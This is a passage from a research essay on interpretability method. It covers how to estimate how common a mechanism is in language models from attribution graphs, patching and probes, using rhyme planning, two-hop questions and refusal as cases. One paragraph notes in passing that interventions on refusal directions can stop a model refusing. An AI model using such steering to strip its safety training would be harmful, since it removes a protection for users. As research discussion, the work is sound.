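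The analogy with patients can treat either the model or the prompt as the patient. If it is the model, the assumption of a shared system is much less safe than it is for people, since Gemma-3 27B uses the line break for rhyme and most other models tested do not. If it is the prompt, every case shares the same weights, but the model can still use different parts of them for different prompts. Unlike neuropsychologists, researchers who study models can choose the lesion, undo it and repeat it on any number of prompts. But they must also decide for themselves what counts as a typical two-hop question, whereas patients with aphasia exist whether or not anyone studies them.

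### What a biased sample leaves open

Suppose researchers can read the graphs for a quarter of the prompts in some class and find a mechanism in 80% of those, an invented figure. If u is the unknown share of the unreadable prompts on which the mechanism operates, then

prevalence = 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × u = 0.20 + 0.75u

The mechanism's prevalence could be anywhere from 20%, if it operates on none of the unreadable prompts, to 95%, if it operates on all of them. It is 80% if the unreadable prompts resemble the readable ones, but the graphs cannot show whether they do.

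More measurements could narrow this range, but some help far more than others.

| Further measurement | Invented result | Possible prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% to 95% |
| Trace many more prompts with the same tool | Same percentages as before | 20% to 95% |
| Improve the tool so that another quarter of prompts become readable | Mechanism found in 40% of them | 30% to 80% |
| Measure accuracy on the unreadable prompts | 60% answered correctly | 20% to 65% |
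| Intervene on 100 random unreadable prompts | Output changes as predicted on 50 | 48% to 67% |

Tracing more prompts reduces only the sampling error in the 80%, which is about 12 percentage points either way with 40 readable prompts. Because readable prompts make up only a quarter of the class, that error moves each end of the range by just 3 points. The model's accuracy can lower the upper limit if the mechanism counts as operating only when it produces the right answer. Accuracy cannot raise the lower limit, because the model may have reached its right answers some other way.

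The intervention narrows the range most because it tests the prompts that the graphs leave out. It has to work without a readable graph, as patching does. Researchers can first try it on the readable prompts to see how often it makes mistakes. Suppose it detects the mechanism on 90% of the prompts that have it and gives a false alarm on 10% of those that don't. If 50% of the unreadable prompts respond, then

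u = (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.50

and the prevalence is 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.50, or 57.5%. The range in the table allows for sampling error from testing only 100 unreadable prompts.

This estimate assumes that the test works equally well on both kinds of prompt. If it detected only 60% of the cases among the unreadable prompts, the same result would give a prevalence of 80%. Researchers who trusted only the false-alarm rate could still conclude that u is at least 44%, so the prevalence is at least 53%. Even then, the intervention rules out most of the lower part of the original range.

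The quarter that Lindsey and colleagues report covers all kinds of prompts, so it cannot be used as the readable share for couplets or two-hop questions. For couplets, they found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. If their labels are right and the absence of planned-word features is not evidence against planning, Haiku planned a word in somewhere between half and all of those poems. This range does not apply to couplets in general, because nothing indicates that the poems were a random sample.

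### Which evidence bears on which claim

Here, "establish" means to provide strong evidence when the experiment is done well, and "support" means to make a claim more likely while leaving serious alternatives open.

| Claim | Trace with interventions | Accuracy rate | Probe | Intervention on many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists in a model | Can establish | Can support, if the test excludes shortcuts | Can support | Can establish that the model uses what was changed, but not the whole route |
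| It is common in a class of prompts | Can support weakly | Can support, if the test excludes shortcuts; can refute, if the mechanism would give right answers | Can support | Can establish; can refute, if no backup hides the effect |
| The behaviour depends on it | Can establish for one prompt; can refute for the class as a whole | No bearing | No bearing | Can establish or refute |
| Other models have it | Can establish, if repeated in them | Can refute a working version in a model that fails the task | Can support | Can establish or refute in each model tested |

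A single case is much stronger evidence against a universal claim than for one. The rabbit trace refutes the claim that language models always improvise their rhymes. Similarly, one correct answer after a mechanism is completely ablated would refute the claim that the mechanism is always necessary.

Failing to find a mechanism in a trace is weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a mechanism is operating on some prompt, and a graph would reveal it 25% of the time if it were operating. After one unsuccessful trace, the probability that it is operating falls only to 43%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise accept that failing to find a problem in a safety audit would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

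The entries for accuracy depend on how precisely someone states the mechanism. A low score is evidence against a complete two-step route that reliably produces right answers, but not against the first step alone, since models often represent the bridge entity and still answer incorrectly.

### Separating the model from the method

When a trace of Haiku conflicts with a rate measured on LLaMA, the cause could be the model, the prompts or the way researchers measured the behaviour. On refusal, for example, Lindsey and colleagues suggest from their interventions on Haiku that the directions found in earlier studies may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself. But they also say Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in those studies, which would mean researchers have to intervene at an earlier step to stop it refusing.

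Arditi and colleagues' result needs a new interpretation if the directions represent harm, but it stands if Haiku differs because of its training. Zhao and colleagues' experiments favour the second explanation, because steering open models along the refusal direction generally made them refuse without changing their judgement of harm. Those experiments did not include Haiku, so they cannot show what its training changed.

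Hanna and Ameisen came closest to removing this problem. They measured success rates, traced prompts and ran interventions in the same Qwen-3 models. They built graphs for both successes and failures with "a" and "an", but traced only successes for couplets. They studied one model family to isolate the effect of size, and they note that comparing families was hard because similarly capable models lacked transcoders.

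A study that removed the confound could use Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3 14B. Both now have public transcoders, and they differ in whether the line break affects the rhyme. For each behaviour, researchers would define a class of prompts and draw 1,000 at random, including questions that allow shortcuts. They would give both models the same prompts and record how often each rhymed, answered correctly or refused.

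They would then trace a random 100 of the 1,000 prompts, whether or not the model had succeeded, and include unreadable graphs in the results instead of replacing them. They would write down in advance what counts as a planned word, a bridge entity or a step from harm to refusal. The people labelling the graphs would not know what the model had answered or how it had responded to interventions. This would require hiding the output labels in the graphs, at least until the labellers had described the intermediate features.

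All 1,000 prompts would also undergo the same patching experiment, using activations from a matched prompt at their ordinary strength. A couplet would receive activations from one with a different rhyme, a two-hop question from one with a different bridge entity, and a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording. Unrelated patches would show how often the output changes by chance. Comparing the patching results with the readable traces would then show how often the patching test misses the mechanism or gives a false positive, as in the calculation above.

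For three behaviours and two models, this would mean 600 traces. Reading them at one to two hours each would take 600 to 1,200 hours, and testing them would take longer. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their experiments take about a day on one H200 GPU, although a 27-billion-parameter model would need more.

If traces and patching agreed within each model but the two models differed, it would become more likely that differences between models explain the conflicts in the literature. If the methods disagreed on the same prompts in the same model, differences between models could not explain the disagreement, and researchers would need to find out what each method was missing. Neither outcome would show how common the mechanisms are in Haiku, which Anthropic could measure by running the same prompts and interventions on Haiku.
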